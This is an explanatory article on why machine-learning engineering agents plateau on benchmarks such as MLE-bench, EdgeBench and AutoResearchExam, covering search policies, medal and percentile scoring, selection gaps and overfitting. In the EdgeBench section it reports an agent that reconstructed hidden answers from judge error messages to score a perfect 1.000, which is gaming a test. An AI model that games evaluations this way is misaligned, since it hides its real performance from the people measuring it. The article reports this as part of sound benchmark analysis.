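# Performance plateaus in machine-learning engineering agents, and whether more search compute helps

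## How these agents search for solutions and how they are scored

A machine-learning engineering agent is a language model joined to software that lets it write, run and revise programs to produce a model that predicts well on new data. The language model is called the backbone, and the software around it, which runs the code and usually directs the search, is called the harness. Most of the tasks used to test these agents come from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive modelling competitions and ranks entrants on a leaderboard. Each competition has a numerical measure of success and a record of what human teams achieved, so researchers can easily compare an agent's results with theirs.

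An agent can keep revising its solution for as long as it has compute, but several studies have found that results on hidden data level off after some hours. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their disagreement depends on details of how the search works and how benchmarks score it.

### One task from start to finish

Kaggle's bike-sharing competition is a small and fairly typical case. The training file gives hourly rentals for the first 19 days of each month over two years, together with the weather, the season and a flag for holidays. The test file covers the remaining days of each month and leaves out the rental counts, which entrants predict. Kaggle scores the predictions by root mean squared logarithmic error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between log(predicted + 1) and log(actual + 1) over all the test hours. Lower scores are better. Because of the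 logarithm, the error depends roughly on the ratio of predicted to actual rentals, so predicting 200 rentals when there were 100 adds about as much error as predicting 20 when there were 10.

In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested their agent, AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), on this competition and others. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE as the base of most later agents of this kind.

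The harness first gives the backbone the competition's description and a short preview of the data, with file sizes and column names. The backbone writes a brief plan and one self-contained Python program, which the harness runs. On the bike data, a sensible first program might split the timestamp into hour and weekday and fit an ensemble of decision trees. If the program crashes, the harness returns the error message to the backbone, which writes a repaired version. A program would crash on the test data, for example, if it relied on the two columns for casual and registered riders, which only the training file has.

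The repaired program trains its model on part of the labelled data, predicts the rest and prints its error on those predictions, which is the validation score. It also writes its predictions for the test hours to a file. A program and its test predictions together form one candidate. A language model reads the printed output and records the score, and the backbone proposes a change, such as a new feature or a different learning rate. The harness runs the changed program and gets a new score. This cycle repeats until time runs out. The harness then submits the predictions of the candidate with the best validation score. The test score compares those predictions with the hidden rental counts, which are not used until this point. AIDE's entry placed 262nd among 3,243 teams. In another of the 16 competitions in the same trial, it beat only 13% of the entrants.

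AIDE's original design lets the backbone choose the validation data. A common choice is five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four of them, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The validation score is the mean of the five results. Every labelled example contributes to the estimate, but the program needs five training runs instead of one. How well the estimate reflects the real test also depends on how the program splits the data. Random folds on the bike data would put neighbouring hours of the same afternoon in both the training and scoring data, whereas the real test covers unbroken stretches at the end of each month, which are probably harder to predict.

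### The five parts of a search

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) generalize this routine in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* so that they can change one piece at a time and measure the effect. They represent a run as a growing graph, where each node is a candidate solution and each arrow leads from a candidate to one the agent made from it. Five choices define the search.

| Part | What it does | AIDE's version |
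|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Estimates how good a candidate is, usually through a proxy, because the true quality is unknown during the run | Mean score over five-fold cross-validation |
| Selection policy | Picks the candidate or candidates to work on next | The candidate with the best fitness, or a crashed one that needs repair |
| Operators | Make a new candidate from old ones | Draft, debug and improve, plus a memory step that summarises earlier attempts |
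| Operator policy | Decides which operator to apply | Draft until a set number of first attempts exists, then debug crashed candidates and improve valid ones |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run | A time limit or a cap on the number of candidates |

Jiang and colleagues write the loop as a short algorithm. The tree T starts with only an empty program s₀ as its root. At step n, the coding operator f takes the current base program s and a summary Σ(T) of the attempts so far, and proposes a new program sₙ = f(s, Σ(T)). The evaluator h gives it a score vₙ = h(sₙ). The harness adds the program and its score to the tree, and the selection policy π picks the next base program, s = π(T). After N steps, the agent returns the program with the highest score.

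Each improvement makes one "atomic" change, such as a new optimiser, so that any difference in score can be traced to it. The harness also limits consecutive attempts to repair a broken program. The summary keeps scores, settings and debugging hints and drops the full logs, which would soon overfill the backbone's prompt.

The algorithm treats h as one fixed measure, but each candidate program computes its own validation score, as Toledo and colleagues note, and nothing in the loop guarantees that two programs compute it the same way. AIRA-dojo, the software environment they built for their experiments, addresses this by instructing the backbone in the prompt to use five-fold cross-validation and keep the evaluation consistent.

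Each new candidate solution must be run in full, which often means hours of training. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish before starting the next gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. With so few trials, the agent's choice of which candidate to work on next matters a good deal.

### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

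AIDE searches greedily, always improving the valid candidate with the best validation score. The agent therefore spends little time on weak candidates, but a run may settle early on a decent design and never develop a lower-scoring one that had more room to improve.

Monte Carlo tree search gives neglected branches a turn. Starting at the root of the tree, it steps down repeatedly to the child v with the highest value of

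Q(v) + c √( log N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )

Q(v) is the mean score of the candidates tried so far on that branch, N(v) is the number of visits to v, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A larger c favours less-visited branches more strongly. For example, if a parent has ten visits and c = 0.25, the value in most of the runs by Toledo and colleagues, a child with a mean score of 0.80 and six visits gets about 0.95. A child with a mean score of 0.70 and one visit gets about 1.08, so the search chooses the second child. With c = 0, it would have chosen the first. At the bottom of the tree, the agent makes several new candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to update the means back up the path.

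Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It picks parents at random, favoring better ones, and creates new candidates by improving one parent or combining two (crossover). In Toledo and colleagues' version, a candidate's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to its score, and new candidates replace the weakest members of the population.

AIRA2, a later agent from largely the same group, uses ranks instead, because score scales differ widely between tasks. A candidate of rank r in a population of N gets the weight (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where a low temperature T favours the top-ranked candidates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T = 0.2, which makes selection close to greedy. In a population of five, the weights are 3,125, 1,024, 243, 32 and 1, so the best candidate becomes the parent about 71% of the time and the second best about 23%.

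One AIRA2 run, on a competition about magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, shows how continuing from a weaker candidate can help. At step 14, the agent gave its neural network a second quantity to predict during training, and the validation score fell. A greedy search would have returned to the better parent, but AIRA2 continued from the weaker candidate. The backbone model identified from the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and had not finished converging. The next version, which was larger and trained for longer, reached bronze-medal level. A crossover with a much weaker candidate then added more efficient data preparation, and the solution eventually reached gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues selected this run as an example, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not indicate how often it helps.

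### MLE-bench and its subsets

Much of the evidence on plateaus comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, excluded the less carefully vetted "community" ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. These span text, images, audio, tables and other kinds of data. The team rated each competition's complexity by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting model training time. They rated 22 competitions as low (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

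Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, MLE-bench makes a new hidden test set from the public training data, normally using 10% of it, and compares the agent's score on that set with those on the original human leaderboard. Chan and colleagues checked that example submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets. The comparison with humans is still approximate because agents are tested on different examples and can often use newer methods than the original entrants could.

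Human entrants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard. Agents on MLE-bench get a tool that checks whether a submission file is valid but gives no score. Until the run ends, an agent can judge its performance only from its own validation data.

By default, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU), 36 virtual processor cores and 440 GB of memory. The rules forbid agents from writing predictions by hand or looking up other people's solutions. In the first tests, the best combination, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, reached medal level in 16.9% of attempts. Newer agents score much higher.

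A single pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and researchers usually repeat each competition at least three times, so many use only part of the benchmark. MLE-bench Lite consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions and has 158 GB of data, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. Another subset, which OpenAI used in its report on GPT-5, has 30 competitions, of which 5 are low-complexity, 20 medium and 5 high.

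An agent's medal rate depends heavily on which of these task sets is used. When Toledo and colleagues ran their greedy agent with OpenAI's o3, it won medals in 55.0% of runs on the low-complexity tasks (Lite), 31.6% on the full benchmark and 25.8% on the 30-task subset. An agent that plateaus at 50% on Lite would therefore be much weaker than one that plateaus at 50% on the 30 tasks.

### Medals and percentile ranks

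Raw scores can't be meaningfully averaged across competitions because competitions use different metrics. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists gold-medal thresholds for several MLE-bench tasks, including an area under the curve of 0.998 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and a log loss of 0.114 (lower is better and 0 is perfect). Benchmarks therefore convert every score into a position on the human leaderboard.

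The older summary is the medal rate, the share of runs whose test score would have earned at least a bronze medal. MLE-bench takes over Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | First 100 places | First 50 places | First 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |
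| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |

Under these rules, the share of teams an agent must beat to win a bronze medal depends on the size of the competition. The benchmark's competition on detecting insults had 50 teams, so 20th place is enough for bronze, which means beating about 60% of the field. Its competition on telling ships from icebergs had 3,330 teams, and an agent must place at least 333rd, ahead of about 90% of them.

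The other summary is the percentile rank, the share of other leaderboard entries that the submission beats. With N entries and the agent in place R, where 1 is best,

P = 100(N − R)/(N − 1)

First place scores 100 and last place scores 0. AIDE placed 262nd of 3,243 in the bike competition, for a score of 100 × 2,981/3,242, or about 92.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank because the medal rate changes only when an agent crosses a medal threshold. In a competition with 1,001 entries where the top 100 win medals, an agent that climbs from 951st place to 451st moves from the 5th percentile to the 55th, but its medal rate stays at zero, while an agent that climbs from 101st to 100th gains a medal and only a tenth of a percentile point. In AIRA2's own results on a competition about translating images of molecules into chemical notation, the mean percentile rank rose from 19.7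 after three hours to 28.2 after twelve. That range is far below any medal threshold, so the medal rate would have stayed flat while the agent improved.

Percentile rank also has a weakness, because it counts a gain of ten percentile points at the bottom of the leaderboard the same as one at the top, where the human competitors are stronger and further gains are harder.

### What "more compute" can mean

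Studies often report compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, so 24 GPU-hours could mean one processor running for a day or eight running for three hours. The processors also differ in speed and memory.

Longer runs give the same agent time for more rounds of revision and slower experiments. Chan and colleagues extended AIDE's runs with GPT-4o from 24 to 100 hours per competition and raised the cap on candidates from 500 to 5,000. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%.

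Parallel workers let a single run use more processors, and they share their results. In AIRA2, eight workers, each with its own GPU, draw parent solutions from a shared population, so one worker can build on another's good solution. When a worker finishes a task, the harness gives it a new one without waiting for the others.

Independent attempts share nothing with each other and are usually scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If c of n recorded attempts at a competition won a medal, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 medals in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. Averaged over the benchmark, pass@k for o1-preview with AIDE rose from 16.9% for one attempt to 34.1% for eight.

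Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the winning attempt. In their slides on the benchmark, Chan and colleagues defend it by arguing that when a task has an automatic metric, people can run many attempts in the real world and keep the best. This works only to the extent that the available metric agrees with the hidden one. A more realistic version is best-of-K, in which the agent generates K candidates independently and submits the one with the best validation score. It can do no better than pass@k on the same candidates, and it does worse whenever validation picks the wrong one.

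Stronger hardware lets each experiment train a larger model or finish sooner, but only if the agent uses it. Toledo and colleagues gave their agents an Nvidia H200, which has 141 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB on an A10. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o on no GPU, one A10 and two A10s, and got medal rates of 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2%, differences within the margin of error. In the logs they read from the two-GPU runs, they found no attempt to use the second GPU.

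Toledo and colleagues conclude from cases like this that extra compute of any kind raises performance only if the environment lets the agent use it, the validation signal guides the search correctly, the operators can produce better candidates, and the search policy spends the time on promising ones. A shortfall in any one of these can cause a plateau by itself.

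## What a plateau is and what the performance curves show

To see how extra time affects a run's score, researchers plot an anytime curve, which shows the score the run would receive if they stopped it at any given moment. They save the agent's chosen candidate at regular intervals, score each saved copy on the hidden test data, and average the results over many runs.

A performance curve slows when the score is still rising but each extra hour adds less than the hour before. A plateau is a stretch where more compute brings no measurable gain in test performance, and a reversal is a fall in test performance as the run goes on. Most published curves slow, as expected, since a search usually finds the easy improvements first.

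More runs make smaller gains measurable. When Toledo and colleagues ran their greedy agent with o3 20 times on each MLE-bench Lite task, the standard error of its medal rate was 1.5 percentage points. With the same spread and ten runs per task, the error would be about 2.1 points, so a one-point difference between two separate experiments would be indistinguishable from noise. Comparing the same runs at two different hours is more precise, because a run that starts with a lucky design usually keeps it.

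### Ceilings and steady gains per doubling

Suppose an agent gains four points each time its running time doubles. It gains four points between hours 1 and 2, and another four between hours 12 and 24. That second gain is only a third of a point per hour, so the curve looks flat on a graph with an ordinary time axis. The curve of an agent near its performance ceiling looks much the same, but that agent's gain per doubling shrinks towards zero. If both ran for a second day, the first agent would gain four more points and the second almost none. On a logarithmic time axis, which gives every doubling the same width, the first agent's curve is a straight line, while the second's levels off.

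*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, has unusually detailed data on how agents' performance changes over time. The team tested five models on 134 tasks, with three 12-hour runs per model on each task. Of these tasks, 39 are scientific or machine-learning problems, and the rest include software engineering, formal proofs and games. Scores range from 0 to 100. The gains per doubling below are calculated from the team's published averages, and the last two columns cover overlapping time periods.

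| Backbone | Score at 2 h | Score at 12 h | Gain, 2 to 4 h | Gain, 4 to 8 h | Gain, 6 to 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

GLM-5.1 gained about the same amount from every doubling of run time, so it showed no sign of a ceiling within 12 hours. The gains per doubling roughly halved for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 added only 0.4 points in its last two hours, which would look like a plateau on a graph with a linear time axis, but it gained 3.2 points over its last doubling. GPT-5.4's late slowdown is harder to interpret because its service was often interrupted in the second half of the runs.

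The team also fitted two kinds of curve to the averages. One is a straight line in log time. The other is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Over runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours, the S-curve missed the data by about 0.39 points on average and the straight line by about 0.72. The data therefore favour a ceiling, but the S-curve has an extra parameter to adjust and the straight line also stays within a point. The team describes S_max as the score attainable over the range they fitted, which need not be a limit on what a much longer run could do.

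Averages are also much smoother than single runs. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but the score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after broad changes to the signal processing had stopped helping and the agent turned to the part of the output with the most room for improvement. Someone watching the run just before that jump could easily have concluded that it would not improve further, so a flat stretch in one run is weak evidence of a plateau.

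EdgeBench's curves have two limitations for studying plateaus. Agents can submit work to a judge that holds the hidden cases and get feedback on it. During the benchmark's development, one agent used the errors returned for more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers and scored 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. The team revised or removed the tasks where it found such problems. The curves also record the best score so far, so they can't fall even if the agent's later work gets worse.

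### How to read a flat or falling curve

A best-so-far curve becomes useful when compared with the score of the candidate the agent would submit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) calls these two quantities oracle selection and self-selection. Self-selection submits the candidate that the agent's own validation scores rank first. Oracle selection picks the candidate with the best hidden test score, which is possible only in analysis after the run.

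Suppose candidate i is ready at time tᵢ and has validation score Vᵢ and test score Tᵢ, with higher scores better. The curves are then

- oracle: O(t) = the highest Tᵢ among candidates ready by time t
- self-selected: S(t) = the test score of the candidate with the highest Vᵢ among those ready by time t
- selection gap: G(t) = O(t) − S(t), which is never negative

A run keeps its old candidates, so O(t) cannot fall, and any fall in S(t) widens G(t). Such a reversal is always a failure of selection, because the run had already made a better candidate and then switched to a worse one.

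An invented run with four candidates illustrates the calculation:

| Hour | Validation score of new candidate | Test score of new candidate | Self-selected curve | Oracle curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

At hour 12, the agent switches to a candidate with a higher validation score but a lower test score, and the self-selected curve falls. At hour 20, it produces the candidate with the highest test score of the run, but the self-selected curve stays flat because that candidate ranks second on validation. The self-selected curve can therefore stay flat even when the agent is producing better candidates.

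If the oracle curve is flat, the run is no longer producing better candidates, so even perfect selection among them would not help. The run may have stalled because the backbone cannot generate better ideas, misleading validation scores led it to develop the wrong designs, the next improvement needs more hardware, or the task has no room for further gains. A reversal also has several possible causes, since noise, inconsistent scoring and overfitting can each rank the wrong candidate first.

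A rising oracle curve needs more caution than a flat one, because test sets are finite and the highest test score among hundreds of nearly equal candidates is partly luck. That score gradually rises as the number of candidates grows, so some of the apparent progress would disappear on a fresh test set. The reasoning also applies only when the same runs contribute to the curve at every hour. If researchers compare one group of six-hour runs with a different group of 24-hour runs, the longer runs could do worse because they happened to produce worse candidates.

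### MLE-bench's resource experiments in 2024

In an early long test of this kind, Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o for 100 hours instead of 24, which raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. That is roughly 1.5 percentage points for each of about two doublings in time. The team graded AIDE's preferred candidate every hour. AIDE won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly over the rest of the run. The team emphasised in their slides on the benchmark that agents were still making progress after more than 80 hours. By the definitions above, the curve slowed without reaching a plateau.

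The number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next. Chan and colleagues attributed this to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its best attempt, which is consistent with the argument from the oracle curve.

Separate attempts seemed to help more than longer ones. Eight attempts per competition roughly doubled o1-preview's medal rate, and GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts, totaling up to 144 hours, compared with 11.8% for a single 100-hour run. However, the multiple-attempt figures are pass@k, which assumes an oracle picks the best attempt, while the 100-hour result depended on AIDE's own selection. The difference between 17.0% and 11.8% therefore reflects both fresh starts and perfect selection.

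EdgeBench makes a fairer comparison with a much newer model. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had either one continuous 12-hour run or six independent two-hour attempts, and the best score counted in both cases. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so the agent must have gained something from its accumulated work beyond extra chances to be lucky. Independent attempts also have diminishing returns. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, depending on the task.

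In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no clear effect from changing the hardware, and a later experiment had a similar result. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that the average score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex fell slightly when it was moved from A6000 processors to eight faster H100s with a matched budget. Neither experiment rules out that better hardware would help an agent that plans its work around it.

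These MLE-bench figures are mainly of historical interest. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a medal rate of 78.2% on the same 75 competitions. An agent at 8.7% has plenty of room to improve with extra time, so its slowly rising curve is little evidence of where a strong agent would level off.

### AIRA-dojo's 24-hour and extended runs

The clearest reversals come from the 2025 experiments by Toledo and colleagues. They tested agents on the 22 Lite tasks, with 20 runs per task. Each run had 24 hours, one H200 GPU, 24 processor cores and 100 GB of memory. A single program could run for at most four hours, down from nine in MLE-bench, because the shorter limit did not reduce performance in preliminary tests and produced more working candidates. The main experiments used DeepSeek R1 as the backbone.

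The team plotted two medal rates for AIDE over its 24-hour run. The actual medal rate at each moment is based on the hidden test score of the candidate AIDE preferred at that moment. The perceived medal rate uses AIDE's validation scores in place of its test scores. The perceived rate kept rising throughout the run, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

The rise in the perceived rate is weak evidence of progress. AIDE always keeps the candidate with its highest validation score, so that score can't go down even if the search isn't finding better solutions. The widening gap between the two rates is more useful evidence, because it shows that better validation scores were no longer producing better test results.

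After 24 hours, AIDE had won medals in 39.8% of its runs. Toledo and colleagues' own greedy agent, which has the same search policy but better operators, had won medals in 45.5%, and their tree-search agent in 47.7%. The agents' order depended on how long they had run, so a shorter benchmark could easily have ranked them differently. The greedy and tree-search agents differed noticeably at three hours, all the agents performed similarly at ten, and clear differences returned only after about 19 hours.

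AIDE's slight fall was a selection failure, as every reversal is. The flat stretch before it could reflect poor selection, a lack of better candidates, or both, and the self-selected curve alone doesn't show which. Selection was at least part of the problem, since oracle selection at the end of the runs would have added 9 to 13 points to the agents' medal rates. But that gain was measured only at the end, so it doesn't show whether the oracle curve was still rising by then.

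The team then repeated the experiment with ten runs per task and let the agents continue for several days, given as 90 hours in some parts of their paper and 120 in others. AIDE's medal rate stayed on its plateau. The greedy and tree-search agents improved at a similar pace until about hour 50, when the tree-search agent began to decline. The greedy agent later peaked at about 53%, six points above the best result after 24 hours, and then declined too. Validation performance kept rising, and both agents ended with a gap between perceived and actual medal rates similar to AIDE's.

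If the run lasted 90 hours, going from 24 hours to the greedy agent's peak took between one and two doublings of run time. The six-point gain is therefore respectable, and larger than GPT-4o's gain from two doublings in 2024. But a user could not have stopped the agent at its peak, because locating the peak requires the hidden test labels. A user who let the run finish would have received a worse solution than the one already saved at the peak.

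Toledo and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting and call the gap between validation and test performance a fundamental limitation on longer runs. The published curves show only that the agents abandoned better candidates for worse ones, which can happen for reasons other than overfitting. They don't show whether the agents were still producing better candidates after hour 50. The limitation may also depend on the setup, since *AIRA_2*, with scoring outside the agent's control, kept improving for 72 hours.

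### AutoResearchExam and newer models

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) is the strongest recent evidence against a general plateau within one day. It contains 29 open-ended machine-learning research tasks, such as speeding up a language model on ordinary processors or classifying birds against unfamiliar backgrounds. Each agent works for 24 hours without internet access and may submit any number of times. After each submission, a separate program returns a validation score and the time remaining. When a submission sets a new validation record, the benchmark also scores it on hidden test data, without showing the agent the result. The curve of these test scores can fall, because a submission with a better validation score may do worse on the test data.

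Bespoke Labs converts the tasks' different measures to a common reward. A trivial baseline earns 0 and a strong reference solution typically earns 0.5. When the baseline earns 0, the reward is u/(1 + u), where u is the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the reference solution's improvement. For measures with a best possible value, such as accuracy, the benchmark calculates u from the remaining error on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of the same size counts for more near that value.

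With this conversion, equal steps in u add less and less reward. An agent gets a reward of 0.50 at u = 1, 0.67 at u = 2, and 0.75 at u = 3. The reward curve can therefore flatten while u keeps rising at a constant rate.

Bespoke Labs ranks models by the area under this curve, divided by the running time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden test reward the agent holds during interval i, Δtᵢ is the interval's length, and T is the total time. The result is the average reward over the day, so an early improvement counts for more than a late one. For example, an agent that has nothing for two hours, holds 0.4 until hour 12 and then holds 0.6 gets (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12)/24, or about 0.47. An agent that reaches 0.5 at hour 2 and never improves gets about 0.46. The areas are almost the same even though the second agent stalled after two hours and the first finished well ahead, so a study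 of plateaus needs the curve itself.

On average, the curves rose throughout the 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and led for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 moved ahead. By hour 22, Claude Fable 5.1 also narrowly led in the area measure. About 79% of runs with Muse Spark 1.3 still improved after hour 12, the highest share of any model, followed by about 76% for Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6.

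Those shares count how many runs improved, not by how much. In another experiment, on 22 of the tasks, Muse Spark 1.3's average hidden reward rose from 0.403 after the first 200 turns to 0.449 at the end of the full run, while Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.441 to 0.592. Muse Spark 1.3's late improvements were therefore common but probably small. The second half of a 24-hour run also doubles the time spent, so an agent that gains steadily with each doubling should still improve during it.

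The same experiment suggests that much of the gain from a long run comes from a few useful ideas. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier long runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to the models at the start of a new 200-turn run. Claude Opus 5 then reached 0.547, about 70% of the way from its unaided score to the result of its full run. Muse Spark 1.3 reached 0.447, almost exactly its full-run result. Agents may therefore spend much of a long run discovering these ideas, which they can apply fairly quickly once they have them.

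To measure how well improvements carry over to new data, Bespoke Labs averages the area for validation rewards (V) and for hidden test rewards (T) and calculates

relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

With V = 0.60 and T = 0.51, the relative gap is 0.15, so 15% of the apparent performance did not carry over. Bespoke Labs notes that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, because it could exist from the first submission if the test data were harder. V and T are also averages over the whole day, so the figure doesn't show whether the gap widened with time, as it did in AIRA-dojo. Reversals still occurred in at least some runs. In Bespoke Labs' example, Claude Fable 5.1's hidden score on the task of speeding up a language model dropped at one point while its best validation score was rising.

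Models that submitted more often did not do better. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions per task and its hidden-test area was −0.26, so submission counts account for only about 7% of the variation between models. With about nine models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. Submission counts can also understate attempts, because some models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, sometimes tested several variants privately before submitting one. And because the comparison is between different models, it does not establish what would happen if the same model submitted twice as often. The result still counts against the idea that the leading models win simply by making more attempts.

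Newer backbones may explain why these curves kept rising when AIDE's levelled off, but the experiments also differ in other ways that matter. AutoResearchExam's tasks let agents improve on the reference solution, while a medal rate stops rising on a competition once the agent wins a medal there every time. AutoResearchExam's agents also receive validation scores from a fixed external program, whereas AIRA-dojo's candidates calculated their own. A fair test of the backbone's contribution would run old and new models in the same environment.

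### When different agents level off

Other recent studies found that the plateau starts at quite different times. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, gains came early and typically stopped after about nine hours. Agents then spent more of their compute on retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments. Brilliantov and colleagues found that even the oracle curves of four MLE-bench agents flattened after about five to ten hours, apart from occasional jumps. This is evidence that the agents were producing too few better candidates, a problem that improved selection alone would not fix.

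The hour at which progress levels off also varies between agents on the same tasks. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), AIDE and Codex improved quickly on MLE-bench Lite and then largely levelled off. AiScientist, an agent that keeps its plans and results in shared files, started more slowly but kept improving after the other two had stopped. All three used the same backbone model, GLM-5. At least part of AIDE's and Codex's plateau must therefore have come from the agents' design, since further improvement was possible on the same tasks with the same model.

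Li and colleagues studied what agents do as their gains shrink. They ran five agents in single long sessions on all 75 MLE-bench competitions and found that the average response was 30% to 45% shorter in hours 3 to 5 than in the first two hours. Across eight setups, the first five experiments made up about 70% of a session's experiments and brought nearly 98% of its gains, so the last 30% of experiments brought about 2%. Li and colleagues treat response length as a sign of how much reasoning the agent does. But responses might also get shorter because the agent is doing routine work, such as checking on a training job, so shorter responses don't prove that weaker reasoning caused the slowdown.

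In some cases a curve is flat because the agent has stopped working. In 2024, Chan and colleagues saw two general-purpose harnesses end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a circuit-design benchmark, provides a more controlled example, in which one model was run at five levels of reasoning effort. At the two highest levels, its pass rate rose by 10 and 6 points after the second hour, and at the other three it did not rise. At the lowest level, in every run that was still unsuccessful at six hours, the agent had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour, so the longer time limit did not help.

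### Why a long run cut short differs from a short run

Researchers can measure an agent's six-hour performance by giving it a six-hour limit, or by giving it 24 hours and scoring what it has after six. An anytime curve uses the second method, which takes less compute because one long run supplies every point on the curve. The two methods agree only if the agent would work the same way under either limit.

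Brilliantov and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment. They ran a deliberately simple agent, a single coding session that lasts for the whole time limit, on 29 MLE-bench tasks under several limits. The underlying model was a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts were almost identical apart from the stated limit and the reminders of the time left. Final performance rose steadily with the limit, but runs with different limits had clearly different scores after the same amount of time. The researchers conclude that the agent adjusts its balance between trying new approaches and refining old ones to the time it expects to have.

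The curves show only oracle scores, because the tool with which the agent registers validation scores was removed to keep the harness minimal, and without those scores the agent could not select its own submission. The curves therefore show how the limit affected the candidates the agent made, but not whether the agent would have chosen well among them.

If an agent with a 24-hour limit starts with slow groundwork, its score at hour 6 will understate what it could have achieved with a six-hour limit, and the rise between hours 6 and 24 will overstate the benefit of the longer limit. An agent that quickly finds a decent solution and wastes the rest of its time would create the opposite error. Harnesses can cause the same problem without any planning by the backbone. MLEvolve, one of the agents that Brilliantov and colleagues compared, explores less as the run goes on and increasingly favours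 its best candidates after the halfway point. It is therefore still exploring at hour 6 of a 24-hour run, but has already turned to refinement by the end of a six-hour run. The effect is probably smaller for AIDE, which repeats much the same cycle throughout.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *OWE-Bench* by running separate trials at each time limit. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, including six in machine learning, with full limits of 4 to 18 hours. They tested six models at 1/128 of each task's full limit, then 1/64, and so on up to the full limit. Every model scored higher with more time. GPT models did best under short limits, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full limit.

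The stated time limit affected even agents that never reached it. Of the full-length trials across all 14 leaderboard models, 91% ended because the agent submitted its final work before time ran out. Claude models stopped after about the same share of each limit, yet they gained more from longer limits than the GPT models did. A longer limit can evidently change how an agent works from the start, as well as adding hours at the end.

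Cole and colleagues found that on five of the tasks, doubling the time from half the limit to the full limit raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points. Both models were still 50 points below the estimated ceiling, so they had not reached a plateau on these tasks within the time limits. The benchmark's designers rejected tasks on which frontier agents already scored well, which makes room for improvement more likely than on typical engineering work. The agents' own tests were still unreliable at the full limit, where models scored 18 points lower on average on hidden cases than on the cases they could test against.

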